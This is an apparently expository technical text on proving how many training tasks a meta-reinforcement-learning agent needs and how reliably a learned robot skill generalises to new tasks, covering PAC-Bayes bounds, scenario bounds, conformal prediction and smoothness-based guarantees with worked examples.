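Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, proved how many training tasks are sufficient in one setting. Their agent is not told which task it faces and has to find out by acting. The best policy for such an agent is the Bayes-optimal one, which balances exploring and exploiting to do best on average over the task distribution. The agent doesn't know that distribution, so the method estimates it from n training tasks by placing a small bell curve over each one and adding the curves. It then finds the best policy for the estimated distribution.

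Let R be how much worse this policy does, on average over the true distribution, than the Bayes-optimal one. With a probability of at least 1 − 1/n,

R ≤ 2 C_max · T · V · C_d · (log n / n)^(α / (2α + d)).

Here C_max is the largest possible cost of one time step, and T is the number of steps the agent has. V is the volume of the task space, and d is its dimension (the number of task parameters). α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the probability of a task changes with its parameters, and C_d is a constant that depends on d, α and the size of the task space.

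The dimension d weakens the bound most because it is in the exponent. If α = 1 and we ignore the logarithm, halving the bound takes 2^(d + 2) times as many tasks, which is 8 times as many with one task parameter, 128 times with five and 4,096 times with ten. If nobody knows what distinguishes the tasks, every transition probability has to count as a separate parameter. Even a small environment with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs then has d = 480, which makes the bound useless.

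Real families of tasks often vary in fewer ways than their descriptions suggest. A change in a robot's payload, for instance, may change a dozen numbers in its equations of motion at once. Rimon and colleagues prove a second bound for such cases, whose exponent includes only the number of dimensions along which the tasks actually vary. The bound adds an error for finding those dimensions from a limited sample and for any variation outside them. The proof uses a linear projection, so it covers tasks that lie near a line or a flat plane, but not near a curve.

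The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so an agent may need far fewer tasks than it suggests. It assumes that the task space is bounded, that the agent finds the exact best policy for the estimated distribution, and that the training tasks are independent random draws from P. Tasks picked by a rule such as EISP break the last assumption, so they also cannot serve as the random sample that a statistical guarantee needs.

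Rimon and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an agent had to find a goal hidden somewhere on a half-circle, so a single number, the angle, described each task. They trained a standard meta-learning agent on 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested it on 50 others. It generalised badly with 10 goals and was nearly optimal with 40. Adding imaginary tasks drawn from the estimated distribution improved the results with 20 and 30 goals, but with 10 the agent still did badly, and with 40 it had no room to improve. A few dozen tasks were enough here, whereas the video games, whose levels differ in many more ways, needed thousands. The agents and training methods also differed, so the comparison only roughly illustrates how the dimension of the task space affects the number of tasks needed.

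### Why variety can matter more than count

Where the example tasks lie matters as well as how many there are. Suppose a footballer may have to kick a ball any distance up to 40 metres, all equally likely. If she practises 100 distances spaced evenly over the first 20 metres, the average gap between the distance she needs and the nearest one she has practised is just over 5 metres. If she practises only 10 and 30 metres, the average gap is exactly 5 metres. In a family of tasks where performance falls steadily as this gap grows, as in the clustering case of Zhou and colleagues, those two examples would serve her about as well as the hundred.

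The practice tasks also have to vary in every property that will change in use. An agent that has practised on a million levels with the same gravity has no information about how to act when gravity is different, and more of those levels won't help.

An experiment with the Procgen games shows what can happen when agents get a lot of practice with little variety. Cobbe and colleagues changed the games so that every episode began at the same level, and each success moved the agent to the next level in a fixed sequence. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. Although their training scores had risen steadily, a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

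Two mazes can have quite different layouts and still require the same few turns, so a difference in task parameters may not matter to the agent. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, therefore measure a level's novelty by comparing the student's situations and actions in that level with those it has already experienced. They argue that teachers guided by regret alone make levels steadily more complex without accounting for this kind of novelty, so they combine the regret and novelty scores.

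More variety can also make learning harder, because a single network has to fit all the tasks at once. Cho and colleagues found that one policy trained on every task did worse on average than separate policies. In the simulation with varying gravity and friction, training the original policy further on all 1,000 tasks left its coverage at 31.1 per cent. On Procgen, the smallest network almost completely failed to learn.

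## What can be proved about new tasks from the same distribution?

The bound of Rimon and colleagues gives a sufficient number of training tasks before training starts. Someone who already has a trained skill usually wants to know how often, at most, it will fail on new tasks. They can test the skill on fresh tasks, derive a bound from the tasks it trained on, or look for a level of performance that it reaches on nearly every task.

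All of these methods treat the skill as a fixed rule that turns a task into a result. The proofs are the same whether the rule is a set of regressions, a hypernetwork or a single network with the task as an input, so results stated for "policies" or "controllers" also hold for parameterised skills. But the proofs require the tasks to be independent random draws from P, the distribution of tasks the skill will be used on.

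### Testing a finished skill on fresh tasks

Suppose a tester draws 100 held-out tasks from P, runs the skill once on each and sees 100 successes. The skill's true failure rate on new tasks from P, ε, may still be above zero. If ε were 3 per cent, the chance of 100 successes would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 per cent, and a higher ε would make that chance smaller. The tester can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below about 3 per cent.

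With k failures in n tasks, the upper limit is the value of ε that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

The left side is the probability of k failures or fewer, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0 per cent after no failures in 100 tasks, 4.7 per cent after one, 6.2 after two and 10.2 after five. Proving a limit of 1 per cent takes 299 tasks without a failure, and a limit of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

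The confidence level refers to the draw of tasks. If many testers each drew their own 100 tasks, at most 5 per cent would get a limit below the true failure rate. Nobody can tell from the results whether a particular tester's limit is too low.

With one rollout per task, the limit applies to the average failure rate over tasks, so some tasks may still fail much more often. The average does restrict how common such tasks can be. If it is at most 3 per cent, no more than 10 per cent of tasks can have a failure rate of 30 per cent or more, because that many tasks failing at that rate would alone bring the average to 3 per cent.

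The tester also has to settle on the skill before the test. Suppose a team has 20 skills, each with a true failure rate of 3 per cent, and tests each on its own 100 tasks. At least one skill will get a perfect score with a probability of about 62 per cent. If the team then picks that skill and claims a failure rate below 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the stated confidence is wrong. The team can correct for this by dividing δ among the candidates. Each of the 20 gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and a perfect score then gives an upper limit of 5.8 per cent on the failure rate, which holds whichever skill the team picks.

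The shares don't have to be equal. A team that expects one skill to perform best could give it half of δ in advance and split the rest among the others, which would tighten the limit for that skill and loosen it for the others. PAC-Bayes theory extends this idea from a short list of candidates to all the policies a learner could produce.

### Learning and certifying on the same tasks

Held-out tasks have a cost, since the agent can't practise on them. In robotics, where each task may be a real object or a real room, that cost can be high. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, showed how to bound a controller's performance in new environments using only the environments it trained on. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".)

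The method works with probability distributions over policies. Before looking at any training task, the researcher chooses one distribution, the prior Q₀. After training, the researcher chooses a second, the posterior Q. On each new task, the agent draws a policy from Q and runs it. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to follow from Q₀ by Bayes' rule. The bound still holds if the prior is poor, though it is looser.

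The price of learning is the distance that Q has moved from Q₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a finite list of policies it is

KL(Q‖Q₀) = Σᵢ Q(i) log(Q(i)/Q₀(i)),

with natural logarithms. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If the prior gives 20 policies equal probability and the posterior puts everything on one of them, it is log 20, or about 3.0, which corresponds to dividing δ by 20.

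For neural networks, Q and Q₀ are usually normal distributions over the weights. If both have the same spread, shifting the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds ½ to the divergence. Shifting 20 weights by that much gives a divergence of 10, and shifting 10,000 gives 5,000.

Let each task have a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Write Ĉ(Q) for the average cost on the n training tasks and C(Q) for the expected cost on a new task. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training tasks,

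C(Q) ≤ Ĉ(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

If a skill fails on 8 per cent of 1,000 training tasks, the divergence is 10 and δ = 0.01, then the logarithm is 8.75 and the square root is √(18.75/2000), or 0.097. Adding this to the training failure rate shows, with 99 per cent confidence, that the skill fails on at most 17.7 per cent of new tasks.

This form allows the same margin whatever the failure rate, although a rate near zero varies less from sample to sample than one near a half. A tighter form takes this into account. It uses the divergence between two failure rates p and q,

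kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and limits C(Q) to the largest value for which

kl(Ĉ(Q)‖C(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ)) / n.

In the example, the right side of the inequality is 0.01875, and the largest failure rate that satisfies it is about 14.3 per cent. Majumdar and colleagues train with the simple form, which is easier to optimise, and report the tighter form.

The researcher must choose the prior before seeing the training tasks. Otherwise, they could set it equal to the posterior, and the divergence would be zero even if the skill had memorised every task. The posterior can depend on the training tasks because the bound holds for all posteriors at once. A learner can therefore search for the posterior Q that minimises the right side of the bound, weighing a better score on the training tasks against a larger divergence.

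Whether PAC-Bayes beats a held-out test depends on how much the skill needs the extra training tasks. With the same 1,000 tasks, a researcher could train on 500 and test on the other 500. If the skill still failed on 8 per cent of the test tasks, the held-out limit at 99 per cent confidence would be about 11 per cent, below the 14.3 per cent from PAC-Bayes. In this example, PAC-Bayes is the better choice only if training on half as many tasks would make the skill noticeably worse.

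### How tight the bounds were

Majumdar and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at a constant speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot measured distances in 20 directions and steered by a weighted sum of their inverses, so that near obstacles counted most. The researchers listed 50 sets of weights, gave them equal prior probability and used the bound to choose the posterior. A collision within five seconds counted as a failure. They ran each finished controller in 100,000 new environments to see how tight the guarantees were.

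| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate (99% confidence) | Success rate in new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

Going from 100 to 10,000 training environments hardly improved the controller. What improved was the part of its performance that the researchers could prove.

These bounds are tight partly because the list had only 50 equally likely policies, which limits the divergence to log 50, or about 3.9. The researchers also used 100 environments to train a more flexible controller with ten adjustable parameters. It succeeded in about 92.5 per cent of new environments, slightly more than the controller from the list, but its guaranteed success rate was only 77.6 per cent. Guarantees are therefore a poor way to rank skills, because the skill with the lower guarantee may be better.

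In the hardest case, a neural network used a depth image to set the position and angle at which a simulated robot arm grasped an object. It was trained on 2,000 objects from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 three-dimensional models. The prior favoured grasps close to the object's centre, a sensible guess before any learning. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6 per cent, and the network grasped 82.0 per cent of 1,000 test objects. A similar network trained without the divergence penalty grasped 78.0 per cent. This compares only one network of each kind, but it suggests that the penalty can help learning as well as supply a bound.

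If those 1,000 test objects were a random sample, they alone support a stronger guarantee. With 820 successes, the held-out formula gives a success rate of at least 79 per cent at the same confidence level. The PAC-Bayes figure does not require any test objects.

The last experiment used a physical 75-gram drone. The researchers fitted a simple model of its flight, trained in 1,000 simulated obstacle courses and obtained a guarantee of 88.6 per cent success. In a netted area with real obstacles, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This is consistent with the guarantee but only weak evidence for it, because the exact 95 per cent interval for 18 out of 20 runs from roughly 68 to 99 per cent. The guarantee also applies only to courses from the simulator, and real obstacles and real flight come from a different distribution. Majumdar and colleagues derive a separate bound for that case, but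 it requires a limit on how much the two distributions differ.

In all these experiments, the bound is on an average over both the tasks and the policies drawn from Q. A single policy drawn once and used permanently could therefore be a bad one. Majumdar and colleagues accept that safety-critical uses may need a single fixed policy, and leave the conversion to future work.

### New data from one task

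In the proofs so far, each task counts as one independent piece of data. Inside a rollout the data are far from independent, because each state depends on the one before. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a PAC-Bayes bound that allows for this dependence. Let V(Q) be the expected discounted return of policies drawn from Q, and V̂(Q) an estimate of it from n recorded episodes of H steps each. With probability at least 1 − δ,

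V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − √( R² (1 − γ²ᴴ) · m · (KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(√2/δ)) / (n (1 − γ²)) ).

Here R is the largest one-step reward and γ is the discount factor. The new quantity, m, is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which an agent's starting state no longer affects where it is likely to be. When m is large, a long episode contains little independent information, so the bound is looser.

Suppose, for example, that γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01, the divergence is 10, and there are 1,000 long episodes with rewards of at most 1. The return can't exceed 100. The bound is 2.7 below the measured return if the mixing time is 10 steps, and 27 below it if the mixing time is 1,000 steps. According to Zitouni and colleagues, earlier bounds of this kind grew so fast as γ approached 1 that they were useless at γ = 0.99.

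The bound does not cover new tasks, because the recorded and future episodes come from the same decision process, with the same dynamics, rewards and distribution of starting states. Zitouni and colleagues describe their aim as a guarantee for unseen trajectories, and they train and certify a separate policy for each of four simulated walking or running bodies. A certificate for one of these bodies gives no information about a body with longer legs.

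To include new tasks, it is simpler to treat each episode as a single data point, as Majumdar and colleagues do, than to make the task parameters τ part of the starting state. With the second approach, every episode would begin with a random task, but τ stays the same throughout an episode, so the starting state would affect every later step. The mixing time would then be at least as long as the episode, and the bound would probably be too loose to use.

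Even for a single task, the certificates in the experiments depend on an unproved estimate. The exact mixing time of a simulated robot is unknown, so Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how long rewards stay correlated. If the estimate is too low, the certificate is stronger than justified. To guard against this, they compare several estimates and use the largest.

### A level that nearly every task will reach

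The scenario approach, a method from optimisation theory, puts an upper bound on the violation risk, which is the chance that performance on a new task falls below a threshold. The method sets this threshold from the test results.

Suppose the skill is fixed and a tester knows its performance J on each of n randomly drawn tasks. The tester takes the worst of these values as the threshold. With confidence 1 − δ, the risk that a new task goes worse than that is at most the ε that solves

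(1 − ε)ⁿ = δ.

For a risk of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, n is 299. The chance that a random sample of 299 tasks includes none of the worst 1 per cent of all tasks is 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5 per cent. If the sample does include one of them, the sample's worst value is at least as bad as that task's, so no more than 1 per cent of all tasks can be worse.

For instance, if the lowest success rate on 299 random targets is 82 per cent, the tester can claim that the skill has a success rate below 82 per cent on at most 1 per cent of targets. The arithmetic is the same as for 299 successes in a row, but this test puts an upper limit on the share of tasks on which the skill does badly, while the held-out test puts one on the average failure rate.

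A single outlier task can lower the threshold. The tester may instead discard the k worst tasks and use the worst result among the rest, provided they choose k before seeing the results. The risk limit then comes from the held-out formula, with k in place of the number of failures. Discarding five of the 299 tasks raises the threshold, but it also raises the risk limit from 1 to about 3.5 per cent.

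### When each task is known only from samples

The calculation assumes that the tester knows J exactly on every sampled task. In practice, J is an average over rollouts, and the tester has to estimate it from only some of them. Schnitzer and colleagues give a single guarantee that accounts for both the uncertainty in these estimates and the uncertainty from sampling only some of the tasks.

The method divides the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. Any learning algorithm can train the policy on the training set. In each verification environment, the method records many trajectories and counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. These counts give a range for every transition probability. With probability at least 1 − γ, the true probabilities all lie within their ranges (γ here is a small error probability, not a discount factor). A planning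 algorithm then computes the policy's worst performance across all environments within those ranges, which gives a lower bound on J for that verification environment.

These lower limits can be wrong. With 300 environments and γ = 0.0001, the chance that all of them are right is about 97 per cent, too low for an overall confidence of 99 per cent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore prove a version of the scenario bound that holds even if a few of the limits are wrong. It counts those environments as violating the threshold, which raises the risk limit slightly but keeps the confidence high.

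They tested the method on six standard problems. They used 300 verification environments for five of them and 150 for the Firewire protocol, with up to a million trajectories in each environment. The table compares the certified threshold with the policy's true worst performance, and the certified risk with the share of 1,000 new environments in which the policy did worse than the threshold. Overall confidence was 99 per cent.

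| Problem | True worst performance | Certified threshold | Certified risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaches its target safely | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoids a collision | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Firewire protocol (lower is better) | 0.1946 | 0.1967 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle with unreliable radio links | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game, expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
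| Chain, expected steps (lower is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The thresholds are within about 1 per cent of the true values, so estimating the environments from trajectories made little difference here. The risk limits are looser, mostly because a limit that holds with high confidence must allow for an unusually lucky sample. By symmetry, the chance that a new environment is worse than all 300 earlier ones is about 1 in 301, or 0.33 per cent, close to what the researchers observed. Even with exact knowledge of every environment, though, the limit for 300 of them at 99 per cent confidence would be 1.5 per cent.

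A policy can also have a valid guarantee and still be useless. On the vehicle problem, a policy from a different learning method had the same certified risk of 2.7 per cent, but its certified probability of success was 0.0002.

The problems are small by the standards of robot learning, with at most about 81,000 states, and the main method requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible. The risk calculation depends only on the number of verification environments, so for a larger system, a tester could replace the counting step with any other method that gives a lower limit on J with known confidence, such as repeated rollouts. Only the dynamics varied between environments in these experiments, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that their theorems also hold when the reward varies, as it does when a kicking skill has to hit different targets.

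### Scenario bounds without a test set

A verification set uses up tasks that could have gone into training. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by deriving the scenario guarantee from the training tasks. They look for the policy with the best worst-case performance on 200 sampled tasks, then count the support tasks, those whose removal would change the solution. The fewer the support tasks, the less likely the policy is to be tailored to the sample, and the lower the risk limit. The count has much the same function as the divergence in PAC-Bayes.

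The reuse can make the guarantee much weaker. The main algorithm finished on ten of eleven problem instances. On nine of these, the risk limit was between 14.7 and 51.6 per cent, and on the tenth it was 100 per cent, which is no guarantee. The risk on new tasks was about 10 per cent at most and often below 2 per cent. For a policy fixed beforehand and then tested on 200 fresh tasks, the limit would have been 5.6 per cent at the same very demanding confidence level of 99.999 per cent.

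A simpler algorithm did worse in this respect. It merged the 200 tasks into one model with a range for every transition probability, and planned for the worst case within those ranges. A task counts as support if it sets either end of any range. In a model with thousands of transitions, nearly every task sets at least one, and the limit was 100 per cent on every problem except a toy example.

For their tighter bounds, Rickard and colleagues also assume that the algorithm has found the best policy for the sample and that this policy is unique. They give numerical evidence that their algorithm converges, but no proof. A bound computed from a fresh test set needs neither assumption, because it applies to whatever policy the algorithm returned.

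### Why the tasks must be a random sample

If the tasks are not a random sample from P, these formulas can give a false result. Suppose 20 per cent of the tasks in a family are impossible, and a teacher program that selects for learnability avoids them. The agent may succeed on all of the last 100 tasks it practises in training. The held-out formula would then give a failure rate below 3 per cent, although the true rate is at least 20 per cent.

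Active selection can also overstate the failure rate. The EISP rule of da Silva and colleagues repeatedly had their catapult practise on a difficult stretch of terrain, so the failure rate on those practice targets would probably have been higher than the rate over the whole range. In either case, the proofs do not apply, because the teacher chose each practice task in light of earlier results, and so the tasks were neither independent of each other nor distributed as P.

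To repair this, the agent can practise on whatever tasks help it most, after which the developer freezes the skill and a tester draws new tasks at random from P. Given the frozen skill, the results on those tasks are independent, so the held-out limit and the scenario limit both apply in full, however the skill was trained. Schnitzer and colleagues rely on this when they use one theorem to certify policies from two different learning methods. But if the developer uses the test results to improve the skill, those tasks become training tasks and the next guarantee needs another fresh sample.

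PAC-Bayes has no equally simple fix, because its bound is calculated from the training tasks. A researcher who wants both active practice and a PAC-Bayes bound could first let the agent practise on chosen tasks, use the result as the prior, and then continue training on a separate random sample of tasks. The prior would then be independent of the tasks used to calculate the bound.

Random draws can also be less independent than they look. Suppose a tester visits 10 randomly chosen kitchens, has a robot grasp 10 objects in each and sees no failures. If failure depends mostly on the object, the 100 attempts may be equivalent to nearly 100 independent tests. If the lighting or the worktop determines whether the robot succeeds, they are equivalent to only 10, and the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

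Finally, P is the distribution the tester sampled from. The grasping guarantee of Majumdar and colleagues covers other objects in ShapeNet, scaled and dropped onto a table as in their simulator. For a skill with a target position as its parameter, a guarantee from targets drawn uniformly over a board covers further uniform draws, but not a planner that selects the top left corner every time.

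## Can anything be promised about one particular unseen task?

A guarantee for tasks drawn at random from P limits a skill's average failure rate, but it doesn't identify the tasks that fail. A skill that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on average may fail every time on one task in twenty, and someone about to run it on a particular task needs to know whether that task is one of them.

The same gap exists in other fields. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Her predictions may be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older ones. Statisticians call a guarantee that holds on average "marginal" and one that holds for each individual "conditional".

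### A forecast for each task

A tester can make a separate forecast for each task. Suppose the tester runs a kicking skill on some targets and fits a regression that predicts the size of the miss from the target's position. The tester then tries 19 new random targets and records how much each miss exceeds its forecast. If the second-largest excess is 12 centimetres, the tester adds 12 centimetres to every forecast.

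The excess for a new random target is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19. It is above 12 centimetres only if it ranks in the top two, so the enlarged forecast is high enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

This technique is called split conformal prediction. It doesn't require an accurate regression, since an inaccurate one only leads to a larger margin. The 19 calibration targets and the new one must be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition.

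The forecast differs from target to target, but the 90 per cent is still an average, so the forecasts could be too low for every target in the top left corner. To rule this out, the tester would need a method that reaches 90 per cent at each individual target, whatever the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem by earlier statisticians which shows that such a method is useless when targets can lie anywhere, because the expected length of its forecast range is infinite at almost every target.

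This is because the tester has almost certainly never tried that exact target, and nothing in the data rules out a sudden jump in the skill's performance there. More recent work, such as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), still treats this limit as fundamental.

The theorem does not apply to tasks that recur with positive probability. If a skill faces only five fixed targets, for example, the tester can try each one repeatedly. After 59 hits in a row on one target, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the skill misses it at most 5 per cent of the time. To make that claim about all five targets at once, the tester needs 90 hits in a row on each.

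### Guarantees for groups of tasks

A weaker aim is a guarantee for every group of tasks above a certain size. For example, a user might want a failure rate of at most 5 per cent in any group that makes up at least a tenth of the tasks. Showing that the average failure rate across all tasks is at most 0.5 per cent is enough, because even if every failure fell in one such group, that group's failure rate would be at most 5 per cent.

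This approach requires a lot of testing, because it takes 598 random tasks without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. It also excludes good skills, such as one that fails 2 per cent of the time on every task. That skill has no bad group, but its average failure rate is four times the limit. For forecast ranges, Barber and colleagues prove that no assumption-free method can do meaningfully better than this crude approach. The difficulty is that the guarantee must cover every group, including scattered collections of tasks that have nothing in common.

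The tester can do better by defining the groups in advance. Suppose the tester divides the board into ten regions and tries 200 random targets in each. If the skill misses four targets in one region, its failure rate there is at most about 4.5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the limits for all ten regions must hold together with that confidence, the tester has to divide the 5 per cent error probability among them, which raises the limit for that region to about 6 per cent.

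Barber and colleagues apply the idea to groups of similar cases, such as all patients who closely resemble the one in the doctor's office. They adapt split conformal prediction to a restricted collection of groups and show that the loss of precision depends on how complex the collection is. But the guarantee is still an average within each group, so a skill can always fail on a small patch of targets inside a region where it usually succeeds.

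### Coverage through smoothness

To say something about a single untested target, the tester has to assume that sudden jumps don't happen. Write J(τ) for the return of the finished skill on task τ, and suppose that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks:

|J(τ) − J(τ′)| ≤ L · ‖τ − τ′‖.

If the tester has measured the return on τ′, it follows that

J(τ) ≥ J(τ′) − L · ‖τ − τ′‖.

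The return on any task within a distance r of a tested task is therefore at most Lr lower than the return on the tested task. This holds for each task individually, however rare it is. The tested tasks don't need to be a random sample, and a regular grid is usually better because it leaves no large gaps.

The drawback is the number of tests required. The table assumes that each task parameter runs from 0 to 1, that the tester places 10 grid points along each, and that L = 1. Changing one parameter by a tenth of its range can then change the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. At every grid point, an unbroken run of successes is used to show a success rate of at least 95 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence for the whole grid.

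| Task parameters | Grid points | Greatest distance to a grid point | Success rate guaranteed everywhere | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 90% | 1,040 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 88% | 14,900 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 83% | 328 million |

A physical robot might manage the first row. The last is out of reach without a very fast simulator.

The tester also has to know L. Peng and Zhu (2026), in *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for families of tasks whose rewards and dynamics vary smoothly. The optimal action values of two tasks differ by at most

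C / (1 − γ) · ‖τ − τ′‖,

where C reflects how quickly the rewards and dynamics change with the task parameters. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the constant is 100C, because a small difference in reward can add up over many steps.

But this bound is about optimal behaviour, and a learned skill may be far from optimal between its example tasks. In an experiment in the same paper, an agent had to find the curve along which a particle slides fastest from a fixed starting point to a given end point, whose coordinates were the task parameters. When trained on one end point, the agent was accurate only close to it, but training on three neighbouring end points made it accurate over a much wider area. The physics was the same in both cases, so the smoothness of the task family did not ensure that the trained agent's performance was equally smooth.

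Estimating L from the test results is risky too. Suppose a skill has one task parameter and uses a classifier to switch between two kinds of throw. The switch should happen at 0.52, but the classifier switches at 0.50, so targets between 0.50 and 0.52 get the wrong throw, which always misses. The nearest grid points are 0.45 and 0.55, where the skill succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The tester sees a flat success rate, concludes that L is close to zero, and wrongly certifies the targets between 0.50 and 0.52.

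No finite L is correct for this skill, because its success rate drops from 95 per cent to zero at a single point. Peng and Zhu's analysis of how learning errors vary between tasks also excludes places where the best action switches. If testers can read the boundary from the classifier, as with the dart skill of da Silva and colleagues, they can treat each side as a separate family and add tests close to the boundary. A neural network that takes τ as an input usually has no visible boundary. Its output may change continuously but so steeply that the true L is too large to be useful.

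### A distance bound with a known constant

For tasks that differ only in their reward, the constant doesn't have to be guessed. Barreto and colleagues derived it for their agent that combines stored policies by means of successor features. Suppose each stored policy is optimal for a task with reward weights wⱼ, and the new task has weights w. Starting from any state, the agent's loss compared with an optimal policy is at most

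2 / (1 − γ) · ( φ_max · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε ).

The term minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task to the nearest solved one. Multiplying it by φ_max, the greatest length of the feature vector at any step, bounds how much the reward per step can differ between the two tasks. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up that difference over time. The factor of 2 appears because the change in reward can both lower the value of the stored policy and raise the value of the best possible one. The term ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of what the stored policies are worth on the new task.

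Suppose γ = 0.99, φ_max = 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds 100. If the nearest solved task is at a distance of 0.1 and the value estimates are exact, the loss is at most 20. At a distance of 0.5, the limit reaches 100, which guarantees nothing because no loss can be larger than that.

Errors in the estimates are even more damaging. An ε of 0.5, or half a per cent of the maximum return, alone adds 100 to the bound. It would be very hard to show that a neural network's value estimates are that accurate in every state.

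Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent could solve enough tasks to cover the whole space of weights, so that every new task has a solved one nearby. The resulting library of skills would have a guarantee for any task in the family. But the number of tasks needed grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does for the grid. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics never change and that every reward is a weighted sum of the features, so it covers a change in prices but not the addition of a crosswind.

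A bound can be too loose to use even when the method works. In one experiment, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 targets but trained on only four. Its performance also improved on the other eight. The features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, and each task's weights were 1 for its own target and 0 for the rest. The weight vectors of any two tasks were therefore √2 apart, even if their targets were side by side. At that distance, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss.

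*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) instead measures the distance between two tasks by δ, the largest difference between their rewards for any state and action. This measure also works for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. With exact value estimates, a policy that is optimal for one task loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) on the other. This gives a useful limit for the arm. Moving a target by 1 centimetre changes the distance to it by at most 1 centimetre, so the loss is no worse than staying 2 centimetres farther from the target at every step.

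### Warnings before and during a rollout

A user who can't be sure that the skill will succeed may settle for a warning that it is about to fail. Before a rollout, the user can use the forecasts for single targets as warnings and reject any target with a large forecast miss. During a rollout, the user has more information, because a robot's camera images and movements may show that something is going wrong.

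Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a neural network to give such warnings for a drone flying among obstacles. The network received depth images 20 times a second and predicted at each step whether the drone would crash. Since the drone needed about half a second to stop, a warning had to come at least 10 images before a crash. They used the PAC-Bayes method to bound how often the network would be wrong in a new environment, counting both missed crashes and false alarms. They did the same for a robot arm that grasped mugs, with three versions of its policy.

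| | Policy fails | Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | Wrong predictions in new simulated environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
| Drone, extra obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

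The bounds are close to the measured rates, but judging them requires the policies' failure rates in the first column. A predictor that never gave a warning would be wrong only when the policy failed. The best mug policy fails 12.4 per cent of the time, which is not far above the guaranteed bound of 8.7 per cent.

Farid and colleagues give a small worked example in which failures make up an eighth of all cases and the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure. They therefore also derive separate bounds for the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successes for which it raises a false alarm. A designer can then give missed failures more weight and accept more false alarms.

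These separate bounds require enough examples of failure. The policies in the experiments succeeded at most about 88 per cent of the time. A policy that succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time would fail in only about 10 of 10,000 training environments, and the researchers acknowledge that meaningful guarantees would then be hard to obtain.

They also flew a physical drone in 30 trials. Whenever the predictor stopped it, they repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. The predictor gave a warning in all 11 flights that would have ended in a crash and a false alarm in 3 of the other 19. This result is encouraging, but 11 crashes are too few to rule out a predictor that misses up to 24 per cent of crashes.

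Conformal prediction offers a simpler way to set an alarm. The tester can use any score that tends to rise when a rollout is going badly, and records its highest value in each of 19 successful rollouts. If the alarm goes off above the second-highest of these values, a new successful rollout will set it off at most 10 per cent of the time, by the same reasoning as for the 19 targets. This limits false alarms. To limit missed failures, the tester has to calibrate the threshold on failed rollouts instead.

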